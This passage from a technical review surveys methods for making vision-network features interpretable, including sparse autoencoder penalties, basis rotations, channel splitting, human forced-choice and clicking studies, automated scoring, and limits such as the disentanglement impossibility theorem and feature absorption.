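| SigLIP2 | 64 | 0.576 | 0.591 | 0.575 | 0.240 | 0.267 | 0.242 |
| SigLIP2 | 128 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.561 | 0.188 | 0.213 | 0.188 |
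| Supervised ViT | 32 | 0.346 | 0.474 | 0.414 | 0.244 | 0.384 | 0.310 |
| Supervised ViT | 64 | 0.239 | 0.309 | 0.289 | 0.127 | 0.174 | 0.156 |
| Supervised ViT | 128 | 0.155 | 0.193 | 0.164 | 0.065 | 0.079 | 0.066 |

The off-support penalty raised both scores in all nine cases, and explained variance changed by no more than 0.4 percentage points. The gain was large for the supervised ViT, where the Monosemanticity Score rose from 0.346 to 0.474 at *k* = 32, but small for SigLIP2. The ratio penalty helped less, and hardly at all for SigLIP2. On Open Images, a more varied collection of photographs, the off-support penalty raised the supervised ViT's score at *k* = 32 from 0.189 to 0.290.

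These gains are more convincing than the gap Pach and colleagues found between latents and original neurons, which is partly due to the many exact zeros in a sparse code. Jacquier and colleagues compared codes with the same *k*, and the off-support penalty leaves the selected activations almost unchanged. However, they chose each penalty's strength to maximise the Monosemanticity Score on separate validation images. They also computed the score with the same encoder that the autoencoder was fitted to, which may inflate it. The purity results do not have either weakness.

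Without a penalty, both scores fall as *k* grows, even though the reconstruction improves. For the supervised ViT, raising *k* from 32 to 128 increases the variance explained from 78 to 84 per cent but lowers the Monosemanticity Score from 0.346 to 0.155. A larger *k* makes each latent fire on more images, so it is more likely to fire on unrelated ones.

Much of the fall in purity occurs because each latent fires on more images as *k* grows. ImageNet's 50,000 validation images include 50 of each class. With 8,192 latents and *k* = 32, a latent fires on 195 of these images on average. A latent that fires that often cannot have a purity above 50/195, or 0.256. The corresponding limits are 0.128 for *k* = 64 and 0.064 for *k* = 128. The supervised ViT's scores are very close to these three limits, at 0.244, 0.127 and 0.065. The off-support penalty gives an average purity of 0.384, which is possible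 only if some latents fire on fewer than 195 images. Part of the gain in purity may therefore come from a change in how often latents fire.

A top-k autoencoder normally reconstructs best with the *k* it was trained on. Jacquier and colleagues found that training with the ratio penalty also reduced the reconstruction accuracy lost when they kept fewer latents. With the penalty, a linear classifier for CLIP reached nearly its full accuracy of about 82 per cent with far fewer latents. A person who can look at only a few latents per image would therefore lose less information with this code.

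All three encoders are transformers, and the autoencoders take one activation vector per image as input. Nobody has yet shown that the penalties help at individual positions of a convolutional layer.

### Rotating the channels towards sparsity

In *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations*, Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023) search without labels for a rotation of the axes that increases the number of concept detectors. Bau and colleagues had found that random rotations greatly reduce this number. A rotation keeps the number of directions equal to the number of channels and, unlike an autoencoder, has no reconstruction error.

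The search starts from the original channels. Each new direction *w* acts as a yes-or-no detector for some unknown concept, with an output between 0 and 1 at every position:

```
y = sigmoid((w·x − b) / M)
```

The threshold *b* and the width *M* are learned. Among mutually exclusive concepts, such as car, plane and sky, at most one should be present at a position, so most detectors should be off. The sparsity loss is the entropy of the outputs after dividing them by their sum. With two detectors, it works as follows:

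| Outputs | Shares | Entropy (bits) | Maximum activation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.99, 0.99) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.99, 0.01) | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| (0.099, 0.001) | (0.99, 0.01) | 0.08 | 3.40 |

Entropy depends only on the shares, so it is the same for the second and third rows, even though neither detector is on in the third. The maximum activation loss, −Σ share × log₂(output), corrects this by penalising a low output from the leading detector. A third loss penalises detectors that are on at too few positions, and a fourth favours a wide margin between positive and negative cases. Without the third loss, the directions scored well below the original channels on the first of the two measures described next, because a few detectors could cover most positions.

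Doumanoglou and colleagues labelled the detectors with Network Dissection. One of their measures amounts to the sum of every detector's IoU with its best label, and the other counts only the best detector for each label. The first measure improved in all four convolutional networks they tested. The second improved clearly in ResNet-18 but stayed about the same in VGG-16, so the extra detectors there mostly detected concepts that other directions already covered.

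Part of the improvement may also come from the thresholds. The new directions used learned thresholds, while the original channels were on at only 0.5 per cent of positions, which limits their IoU for common concepts. Applying the same kind of threshold to both would show how much the rotation itself contributes.

Directions learned from pixel labels scored much higher on the second measure but lower on the first. The labelled method learned one direction for each of 660 concepts, while several of the unsupervised method's 512 directions often matched the same concept.

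A rotation also requires directions to be perpendicular, which suits independent concepts such as "car" and "red" but not a car and its wheels, which tend to occur together. It cannot produce more directions than there are channels, so it cannot undo superposition. In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) therefore drop the perpendicularity requirement and learn two directions for each concept, one along which the network encodes it and one used to decode it.

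These two directions can differ even in a two-channel layer. Suppose the network writes one concept along (1, 0) and another along (0.71, 0.71). Reading the first concept along (1, 0) also picks up 0.71 of the second. Reading it along (1, −1) gives 1 for the first concept and 0 for the second. An autoencoder can learn this correction if its encoder and decoder have separate weights, but not if they share weights, as in Bozoukov's.

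### Splitting a channel by its inputs

Hesse and colleagues change the network's structure but not its output. They look for channels that matter for two classes through different inputs from the previous layer, such as the one for digital clocks and cauliflowers. They then insert an extra layer that replaces each such channel with three:

1. The first keeps the channel's inputs except those that mainly serve the second concept.
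2. The second keeps the inputs except those that mainly serve the first concept.
3. The third keeps only the inputs that serve neither concept in particular.

Adding the first two new channels and subtracting the third gives the original activation. Suppose a clock image contributes 5 through inputs for digits, 0 through inputs for florets and 2 through shared inputs, for a total of 7. The new channels have activations of 5 + 2 = 7, 0 + 2 = 2, and 2. Combining them gives 7 + 2 − 2 = 7. The rest of the network receives the same value, so its predictions do not change.

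The split channels are real parts of the network, so the usual methods for synthesising images work on them. The image synthesised for the clock channel still showed faint cauliflower patterns, perhaps because the two new channels share some inputs.

The method has a narrower scope than a sparse autoencoder. It uses class labels to find the channels, so it will miss two concepts that occur in the same class. Hesse and colleagues applied it only to the last convolutional layer and split each channel into at most two concepts. They chose the cut-offs for relevance and similarity by hand, and checked the similarity cut-off against WordNet, a database of word meanings. Nearly all pairs of classes below that cut-off were unrelated in meaning. The method automatically selects the inputs that count as serving mainly one concept, by maximising the separation of the two new channels on training images.

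### What an unchanged network costs

Fitting a code afterwards cannot reduce the network's accuracy, whereas training with the part loss of Zhang and colleagues often did. But it doesn't improve the network either, since the later layers still take the original channels as input. A latent for one curve may correspond to a weighted mixture of dozens of channels, each of which also contributes to other latents. To trace a prediction through the latents, one has to re-express every connection in terms of their directions.

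Sparse codes also capture only part of the network's activations. The codes of Jacquier and colleagues explain between 66 and 88 per cent of the variance, depending on the encoder, the images and *k*, and those of Filus and Pokuciński explain 67 to 77 per cent for a convolutional version of DINOv3. A linear classifier was 93.1 per cent accurate on that network's original activations and 89.8 to 92.4 per cent on the latents. For CLIP, keeping only ten latents reduced accuracy from 89.8 per cent to between 56 and 72 per cent. The unexplained variance may be noise, but it may also include concepts that the network uses and the code leaves out.

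Reconstruction error matters most when someone uses the latents to change the network's behaviour. Replacing a layer's activations with the rebuilt ones would add the error to every image. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, avoids this when removing objects from an image generator's output by subtracting only the selected latents' contribution to the activations. Everything the autoencoder failed to capture stays in place. This makes edits safer, but it does not show what the autoencoder missed.

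None of these studies compares its latents or directions with the channels of a network trained under a sparsity constraint. A fair comparison would use the same architecture and interpretability score for both. It would also have to weigh the accuracy lost to constrained training against the variance that a code fitted afterwards leaves unexplained.

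## Tests with human observers, and whether computed scores agree with them

A channel is interpretable if people can understand it, so a computed score is useful only as far as it agrees with people. Researchers test this understanding by showing people examples of what a channel responds to and asking them for a prediction about a new image.

### Choosing between two images

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) introduced the usual test with human observers for channels inside a network. A participant sees nine images that strongly activate a channel and nine that activate it least. The participant then sees two new photographs, one from each extreme, and picks the one that activates the channel strongly. Guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy.

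In Borowski and colleagues' main experiment, ten people familiar with convolutional networks judged 45 channels of InceptionV1. They were right 92 per cent of the time when the examples were photographs and 82 per cent when they were synthesised images. Without examples, they were close to chance. Participants were also faster and more confident with the photographs, which were included only as a simple baseline.

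A second experiment, with 23 people, found no significant difference between experts and lay participants. When participants saw only one strongly activating example and no weakly activating ones, accuracy fell to 73 per cent for photographs and 64 per cent for synthesised images. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) describes a harder follow-up. Participants saw an image with two different regions covered and judged which covering would change the activation less. Synthesised images again helped no more than photographs.

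Participants can achieve high accuracy on a channel that has more than one meaning. Suppose half of the strongest images for the channel for digital clocks and cauliflowers showed clocks and half showed cauliflowers. Nine random examples would then include both, except about once in 256 draws. A participant choosing between new photographs of a cauliflower and a beach would easily pick the cauliflower. The test measures whether people can predict a channel's extreme responses, and they often can even when the channel is polysemantic.

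Correct answers also don't always come from an idea that anyone could put into words. To Borowski and colleagues, the easier channels seemed to show clear object parts or shapes, but the researchers were often surprised that participants had identified the right image.

### Nine networks and an automated observer

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, gave the test to crowd workers for nine networks, from InceptionV1 to recent transformers. They sampled 84 units from each network and had 30 people judge each unit. When the examples were photographs, people were about 80 per cent accurate for every network. No network scored higher than InceptionV1, the oldest, even though some were far larger or had trained on 400 million images instead of about one million.

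These figures depend on using extreme images. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the strongly activating photograph with one from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, and the weakly activating photograph with one from the corresponding low percentile. Accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthesised examples it was close to chance. Activations declined smoothly, with no separate peak for the strongest images, so the harder photographs probably did not represent a different kind of response. People had learned to recognise the images that activated a unit most strongly without understanding much of its other behaviour.

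Zimmermann and colleagues also tested whether rarely active channels are easier to understand, which is the hope behind sparsity constraints. For each unit, they measured the share of positions with no positive activation and the share of images on which the entire feature map had none. Both measures were at most weakly related to human accuracy. The contrast between neighbouring positions in the feature map did not predict accuracy either, with correlations between −0.24 and 0.14. However, these were ordinary networks, and training with a sparsity constraint might also change what the channels detect.

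Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of the roughly 7,000 units in InceptionV1 with human observers would cost about $25,000. Because human tests are expensive, *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) gave the same trials to a simple program that compares images with LPIPS, a measure of perceptual similarity. The program's answers agreed with people's on the early layers of ResNet-50 but were less accurate on later layers.

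In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) then developed a fully automatic score that correlates well with the human results. According to the project's website, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, the score also reproduces the human ranking of the networks. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) applies the score to VGG-19, ResNet-50 and two vision transformers.

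### Getting the answer by elimination

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, object that participants can find the right photograph without knowing what the unit detects. For example, if the weakly activating examples all show corn and so does one of the two new photographs, participants can choose the other by elimination.

To measure this effect, they replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the unit's ranking, which say little about what excites it. Accuracy should then have fallen to 50 per cent, but it was 60.0 per cent for ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. The table compares these baselines with the accuracies from the 2023 study:

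| Network | Accuracy (%) | Baseline (%) | Points above baseline | Share of the possible gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83 | 60.0 | 23.0 | 57.5 |
| ViT-B/32 | 80 | 53.6 | 26.4 | 56.9 |

ResNet-50 has the higher accuracy, but ViT-B/32 is further above its baseline, so subtracting the baselines reverses the ranking. Another reasonable correction is to divide each gain by the largest possible gain, because a network with a baseline of 60 per cent can gain at most 40 points, while one with a baseline of 53.6 per cent can gain 46.4. The last column gives this ratio, which is about the same for the two networks. The experiment therefore shows that raw accuracies are not comparable, but not that ViT-B/32 is easier to interpret.

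The weakly activating examples have another drawback. Borowski and colleagues ranked images by their activations before the ReLU, so these examples show what makes a channel's activation most negative, and the ReLU removes that information before it reaches later layers. An automated observer that compares new images with both sets of examples can presumably also choose by elimination, so this objection applies to it even if its scores agree with the human results.

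### Clicking and describing

Colin and colleagues replace the choice between two images with two other tasks. In both, participants see a synthesised image for a feature, nine photographs that strongly activate it, and heatmaps showing where it is active in each. In one task, they then click where they expect the feature to be active in a new photograph. In the other, they describe the feature in a sentence.

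To score a click, the researchers find the share *p* of pixels in the new photograph's heatmap that have a lower value than the clicked one. They also find p_mean, the corresponding share for the heatmap's average value. The score is

```
s = 0.5 × p / p_mean                            if p is below p_mean
s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − p_mean) / (1 − p_mean)     otherwise
```

Suppose a feature is active in a small region, and 80 per cent of pixels have below-average activation. A click on a pixel with higher activation than 95 per cent of the others scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15 / 0.2 = 0.875. A click on a pixel with higher activation than only 40 per cent scores 0.25.

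A score of 0.5, which Colin and colleagues call the chance level, is the score for clicking on a pixel of average activation. Random clicks average 0.75 − 0.5 × p_mean, where p_mean is the fraction of pixels below the average activation. This equals 0.5 only if half the pixels are below the average, and in the example it is 0.35. Random clicking would therefore score lower on features with small active regions.

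However, people do not click at random and may choose the main object. This would often be right because the researchers chose the features that mattered most for classifying an image. Repeating the control experiment with uninformative examples would show how high people can score this way.

The descriptions receive two scores. Plausibility is the CLIP similarity between a description and small crops from the nine photographs, taken where the feature is most active. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature. Plausibility ranges only from about 0.13 to 0.35, and descriptions paired with the wrong features average 0.19.

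### Results for six vision transformers

Colin and colleagues fitted top-k sparse autoencoders to the last layer of six vision transformers and tested their latents on 377 people. Two of the transformers had learned from class labels, two from images alone (DINOv2 and DINOv3) and two from images with text (CLIP and SigLIP). The last two columns come from a shorter account of the clicking study, Colin, Oliver and Serre, in *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*

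| Model | Clicking (%) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1 to 5) | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Coarse alignment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, class labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 | 78.2 | 47.5 |
| ViT-B, class labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 | 78.9 | 50.6 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 | 84.0 | 41.9 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 | 83.9 | 43.3 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 | 78.2 | 50.7 |
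| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 | 80.0 | 40.8 |

ViT-B scored higher on the clicking task and on both measures of the descriptions than the four models of the same size that learned without class labels. One possible reason is that the study chose features for their importance to ImageNet classes, and ViT-B had learned from those class labels. Participants were most confident about DINOv2 but did worst on it in the clicking task, so their confidence is a poor substitute for a test of their understanding.

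The size of ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 depends on the heatmap method. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks with a different method, the lead shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell below both DINOv3 and CLIP.

They then looked for properties of the models that predict these scores. Focal activation is the Hoyer sparsity of the heatmaps, which is high when a feature is active in a small part of the image. Coarse alignment measures how often a model agrees with people about which of three images is the odd one out, when the images show broadly different things. Fine alignment uses images that differ only in detail. The table gives the correlations across the six models:

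| Property of the model | Clicking | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focal activation | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Coarse alignment | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Fine alignment | −0.41 | −0.47 | −0.33 |
| ImageNet accuracy | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
| Accuracy at outlining objects and regions | −0.54 | −0.77 | −0.69 |
| Accuracy at grouping patches by object | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.12 |

Colin and colleagues conclude that focal activation and coarse alignment predict interpretability while task performance does not. With six models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 in magnitude to be statistically significant. The correlation between focal activation and agreement (0.82) meets this threshold, while the almost equally strong correlation between outlining accuracy and plausibility (−0.77) does not. The data are compatible with a substantial negative relation between some kinds of performance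 and interpretability.

The evidence for coarse alignment is also weaker than it looks. Colin and colleagues describe their figures as rank correlations, but the 0.84 for clicking matches the values in the first table only if it is an ordinary (Pearson) correlation. The rank correlation is 0.77, which is not significant with six models. On a second set of human similarity judgements, the correlations were between 0.6 and 0.71, and none was significant.

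The result for focal activation matters more here because it concerns spatial sparsity. Part of this result could come from using the same heatmaps to measure both focal activation and clicking. Agreement between descriptions does not depend on the heatmaps in this way, and it also rose with focal activation. Zimmermann and colleagues found no such relation, but they compared individual units in the forced-choice test, while the correlations here are between averages for entire models. Models with more focal features may also differ in many other ways that affect how easy their features are to understand.

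Changing a model's training gives better evidence than comparing six existing models. *Does human-alignment benefit interpretability?* reports that people found a version of DINOv2 trained to match human similarity judgements significantly more interpretable than DINOv2 or DINOv3. The retrained model's features tended to be more localised but less visually rich.

All of these models are transformers, so the results may not hold for convolutional networks. Colin and colleagues also report from their own earlier study that the usual practice of testing single channels may hide differences between convolutional networks, because superposition affects some more than others.

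### A language model in place of the observer

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted to images the kind of test that Ferrao and colleagues used on a language model, in which a second model predicts a unit's activations from a description. Their autointerpretability score, published in September 2026, takes five steps:

1. Fit a sparse autoencoder to an image encoder's activations at each patch.
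2. Divide each image into a grid of 4 by 4 cells and have a captioning model describe every cell.
3. Give a language model the captions for five images that strongly activate a latent, together with the activation in each cell on a scale from 0 to 10, and ask what the active cells have in common.
4. Give the language model this description and the captions for ten other images, five strongly activating and five random, and have it predict the activation in each cell.
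5. Compute the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

The language model is given captions, not images, so a latent's score can be low because the captions leave out what the latent detects. But the captions do carry relevant information, since shuffling them in one test lowered the average score from 0.35 to about −0.01.

To check the score against people, Chiaburu and colleagues had participants perform the same two tasks with the images themselves, and kept the answers of 16. They used two latents, one for branches and one for water, with ten test images each. Six of the images did not activate the latent in any cell, so the correlation is undefined for them. On the other 14, the language model's scores and the participants' scores had a correlation of 0.62 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87).

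This suggests that images that are hard for the language model are also hard for people. But researchers use the score to judge which latents are easier to understand, and a test on only two latents, both fairly easy to name, cannot show whether the score does this well.

### Do the computed scores agree with one another?

Chiaburu and colleagues then compared the autointerpretability score with six standard measures, including reconstruction accuracy, sparsity and the Monosemanticity Score. They tested 27 combinations of three kinds of autoencoder, three image encoders and three datasets. Only three pairs of measures had a correlation stronger than 0.6, and none included the autointerpretability score or the Monosemanticity Score. They conclude that no single measure is enough to verify that latents are interpretable.

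The conclusion may be right, but several features of the experiment could have produced the disagreement. The table averages the results for each kind of autoencoder. Matching pursuit picks the best-fitting atom and subtracts its contribution, and here it repeats this 100 times.

| Autoencoder | Latents active at a patch (%) | Monosemanticity Score | Autointerpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 50 | 0.040 | 0.26 |
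| Top-k | 20 | 0.022 | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8 | 0.006 | 0.35 |

Two of the three codes are hardly sparse. Of each autoencoder's 12,288 latents, about 6,100 are active at every patch under the L1 penalty and about 2,460 under the top-k rule. The image encoders represent a patch with only 384 or 768 numbers. Jacquier and colleagues, by contrast, kept between 32 and 128 of 8,192 latents. When an autoencoder has more active latents than numbers to reconstruct, training does little to make it learn separate features. The low autointerpretability of the top-k codes is therefore weak evidence about top-k autoencoders as researchers normally use them.

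Another reason for doubt is that the dictionary atoms of the L1 autoencoders may have stayed close to their random starting directions. Coherence, the largest cosine similarity between any two atoms, is 0.2111 for all six L1 autoencoders fitted to ViT and SigLIP, though training on different encoders and datasets should have produced different values. A coherence of 0.2111 is also about what 12,288 random directions in 768 dimensions would give.

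Chiaburu and colleagues compute the Monosemanticity Score with the formula as Pach and colleagues printed it, which gives low scores to latents that fire on few images. A latent that fully activates on ten of 1,000 images, with a similarity of 0.9 among them, scores 0.00008 instead of 0.9. As expected, the sparsest code has the lowest average score in the table. It also has the highest autointerpretability, so the formula tends to reduce any agreement between the two scores.

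The experiment also measured image similarity with a different encoder for each of the three encoders it studied, although scores from different encoders are not comparable. Connectivity, the share of latent pairs that are active together on at least one image, was exactly 1 in 23 of the 27 combinations, so the results give little evidence about how it relates to the other measures.

The correlations compare averages for whole autoencoders, so they do not show whether latents with higher Monosemanticity Scores are easier to describe than others in the same autoencoder. The user study by Pach and colleagues came closer to testing this, and the scores usually matched people's judgments.

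*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared human and computed scores for individual latents from language models. People saw four texts that activate a latent and one that does not, and tried to identify the one that does not. They were right 65 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent expected from guessing. Across 56 latents, human accuracy had a correlation of 0.84 with a large language model's accuracy on the same task, but only 0.48 with a score based on the similarity of text embeddings.

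A model that performs the same task as people may therefore be a better substitute for them than a similarity measure, though Paulo and Belrose used a small text-embedding model and acted as the human judges themselves. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) describes structural shortcuts in public evaluation data that could inflate automated scores for descriptions.

### Training constraints tested on people

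The original papers on the winner-take-all autoencoder, Elite BackProp, *DISCOVER*, the part loss and PIP-Net report no test in which outside observers predicted or described what a channel detects. Zhang and colleagues named the parts their channels detected, but they did this themselves, knowing what the loss was meant to achieve. Michalski and colleagues' method can also use human judgement, but to change a channel rather than test it.

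Among the convolutional networks in these human tests, the closest to one with sparsity or winner-take-all constraints is a ResNet-50 trained to resist small input changes designed to fool it. This training constrains the network's predictions but does not require its channels to be sparse or to compete. Zimmermann and colleagues found that participants did significantly better with this network's synthesised images than with those of an ordinary ResNet-50, although photographs still helped more.

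A direct test would compare two convolutional networks of the same design and width, only one of which was trained with a sparsity or competition constraint. The same participants could take the forced-choice test and write descriptions for randomly chosen channels from both networks. Some trials could use uninformative examples to measure how well participants do without understanding the channel. Asking participants to list every distinct thing a channel responds to would also reveal channels with more than one meaning, which the forced-choice test can miss.

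## Why features found without labels need not match human concepts

A training loss without concept labels contains no information about how people categorize what they see. Features learned this way match human concepts only where those concepts also happen to suit the loss, for example by describing the images sparsely. Research on disentanglement, which tries to give each underlying property of the data its own unit, shows how much the results depend on the assumption that the desired features suit the loss.

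### The impossibility theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no fully unsupervised method can guarantee disentanglement for arbitrary data. Suppose that independent factors, such as an object's size and brightness, generate a set of images. There is always another set of factors with exactly the same distribution, in which each new factor depends on all the old ones. Both sets can generate the same images with the same probabilities. The images alone therefore cannot determine which set is the true one, and a code that separates the factors of one set must mix those of the other.

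The proof builds the new factors in four steps:

1. Replace each factor's value with its percentile, which spreads the values evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each percentile with the matching value of a standard normal distribution. The factors now form a round cloud that looks the same from every direction.
3. Rotate the cloud so that each new coordinate mixes all the old ones. The distribution stays the same because the cloud is round.
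4. Reverse the second step and then the first, which restores the original distributions.

For example, suppose an object is at the 84th percentile for size and the 50th for brightness. On a standard normal scale, these are 1 and 0. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives 0.71 and 0.71, which puts both new factors at the 76th percentile. If only the size changes, rising to the 98th percentile, both new factors rise to the 92nd.

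The theorem implies only that successful disentanglement requires assumptions that fit the data. Locatello and colleagues do not claim that disentanglement is impossible in practice, and *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that the structure of real data may lead some models to the right factors.

The experiments suggest that the assumptions in use at the time did not fit well enough. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 convolutional autoencoders on seven sets of simple images with known factors. They compared six losses, each at six strengths, with 50 random seeds per setting. Most of the losses encourage the units of the code to be independent. The choice of loss explained 37 per cent of the variance in disentanglement scores. The loss and its strength together explained 59 per cent, and the other 41 per cent came from the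 random seed.

They also did not find a reliable way to pick out the good runs without labels. Reconstruction error and similar measures did not consistently predict disentanglement. Settings that had worked best on one dataset did at least as well as randomly chosen settings on another in 59.3 per cent of trials, and in 54.9 per cent if the disentanglement score also changed. The figure was 80.7 per cent when the dataset and score stayed the same, but computing the score requires labels.

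### What sparsity adds

The third step of the proof requires a distribution that looks the same after any rotation. Sparse features don't have one, because most of their values lie on or near the axes, so an L1 penalty can favour those axes over rotated ones. The theorem still covers sparse factors that vary continuously, but the replacement factors are then curved functions of the originals. A sparse autoencoder's decoder could not rebuild the same data from them, because it can only add up directions. If a layer's activations are sparse sums of independent features, sparsity and a linear decoder can together determine the axes.

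These axes give the sparsest description of the data, which may differ from the one a person would give. Sparse codes, large dictionaries and nearly perpendicular atoms are all defined without reference to people, and Chiaburu and colleagues argue that these conditions may be necessary for a match with human concepts but are not sufficient.

Training can also miss the right axes even when they exist. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations by adding up about 20 of 3,200 random feature directions in a space of 100 dimensions. They fitted four kinds of sparse autoencoder, each with as many latents as there were features. When all features were equally common, the top-k version recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The other three recovered almost none, although they explained about 67 per cent of the variance. When some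 features were much rarer than others, top-k recovered 43 per cent and the others 7 to 9 per cent, mainly the most common ones.

The task is hard because there are so many directions in so few dimensions that dozens of absent features match a typical input as strongly as a present one does. But the near-perfect result for top-k shows that the data contained enough information to find the features, at least when all were equally common. The other three autoencoders found a different dictionary that also reconstructed the data fairly well.

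### Absorption, splitting and instability

Even a perfectly trained sparse code can depart from human concepts when one concept includes another. Every parrot is a bird, so a feature for parrots never appears without the feature for birds. Suppose a layer represents "bird" along (1, 0) and "parrot" along (0, 1), each with strength 1. A dictionary could use these two directions as its atoms. It could also replace the second with an atom of length 1 along the diagonal, (0.71, 0.71), which represents both features at once:

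| Image | Activations | L1 cost with separate atoms | L1 cost with a merged atom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Parrot | (1, 1) | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct the images perfectly, but the merged atom lowers the penalty for every parrot image and doesn't raise it for any other image. Merging therefore lowers the total penalty no matter how rare parrots are. It also helps under a top-k rule, because a parrot then needs one latent instead of two.

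With the merged atom, the bird latent no longer fires on parrots. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues call this feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024). It is easy to overlook because the images that activate the bird latent all still show birds. Class purity and the Monosemanticity Score could both be high, since neither counts the birds that the latent misses.

Chanin and colleagues first produced absorption in a small autoencoder trained on four artificial features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only together with another, more general one, the latent for the general feature stopped firing whenever the specific feature was present. They then found the same pattern in Google's language model Gemma 2. One latent detected words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall,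 where 1 is perfect), but it did not fire on the word "short", which had its own latent.

The latent for "short" had absorbed the missing information. Its direction overlapped with the initial-S direction about a fifth as much as the main latent's did, but it fired about five times as strongly. Removing this latent greatly weakened the model's ability to name the word's first letter. After the part along the S direction was taken out of the latent, deleting the rest had no significant effect.

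"A is for Absorption" found absorption in every language-model autoencoder it tested, including hundreds that others had trained, and changing the autoencoders' size or sparsity did not eliminate it. The paper did not test image models, but absorption reduces the number of active features in the same way in any layer that represents both a general concept and a special case of it.

In feature splitting, a larger dictionary may replace a single latent for mathematics with separate ones for algebra and geometry. In Gemma 2, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a lowercase l. Splitting is a milder problem than a latent that misses some instances of its concept, because the split latents together still cover the whole concept. However, the researcher's choice of dictionary size then partly determines whether "dog" has one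 latent or each breed has its own.

The features can also differ between training runs. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) cites earlier findings that small changes in sparsity, dictionary size or starting weights can produce very different dictionaries with similar reconstruction error. Random starting weights can also lead one neuron to represent unrelated features, an effect called incidental polysemanticity. A latent that appears in only one run may still describe something real, but good reconstruction alone does not show that it is one of the network's own units.

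### Each design can find only some concepts

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) argues that the form of a sparse autoencoder's encoder determines which concepts it can find. A ReLU latent fires when a weighted sum of the activations exceeds a threshold, so it can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from everything else. Suppose pale, medium and dark fur give values of 1, 2 and 3 along some direction. One latent can detect dark fur by firing above 2.5, and another can detect pale fur by firing below 1.5, but no single latent can detect only medium fur. An ordinary ReLU channel has the same limitation with respect to the layer below.

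A top-k encoder compares latents with one another, which allows more flexible boundaries, but it activates the same number of latents for every input. This suits concepts that all need the same number of dimensions. Hindupur and colleagues tested a top-k autoencoder on five artificial concepts that varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. It explained 80 per cent of a concept's variance only when *k* was larger than that concept's number of dimensions.

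They also designed SpaDE, an autoencoder whose latents respond to an input's distance from learned examples. The number of active latents can vary. On artificial two-dimensional clusters, SpaDE had a perfect detector for a concept that no straight line could separate from the others, while the ReLU autoencoder's F1 score for that concept never exceeded about 0.5. On DINOv2 activations for ten ImageNet classes, SpaDE also had the most class-specific latents.

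The results support the claim that different autoencoder designs find different concepts. If a concept is missing from a dictionary, the network may still represent it in a form that the autoencoder cannot isolate. The results don't show that SpaDE is better in general, because the artificial data had exactly the properties SpaDE was built for and the test on DINOv2 used mutually exclusive classes as its concepts.

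### Matching latents to annotated attributes

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (June 2026), Klotz, Dantas and colleagues measured how well latents match concepts that people have labelled. The concepts were 312 bird attributes, such as a striped breast, and the 80 object categories of COCO, a set of images of everyday scenes. Their autoencoders had 128 to 4,096 latents and took as input whole-image embeddings from two transformers, CLIP and DINOv2.

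A concept may be split over several latents, so they match each attribute to a group of up to three. Suppose six images show a striped breast and three latents fire as follows:

| Latent | Striped images on which it fires | Other images | F1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | None | 0.80 |
| B | 1, 2, 3 | None | 0.67 |
| C | 5, 6 | None | 0.50 |

The matching procedure picks A, removes the four images it covers, and then picks C, the latent that best fits the remaining two. Together, A and C have an F1 score of 1. Picking the two best latents individually would give A and B, which together cover no more than A alone. Larger dictionaries produce more matches by chance, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size.

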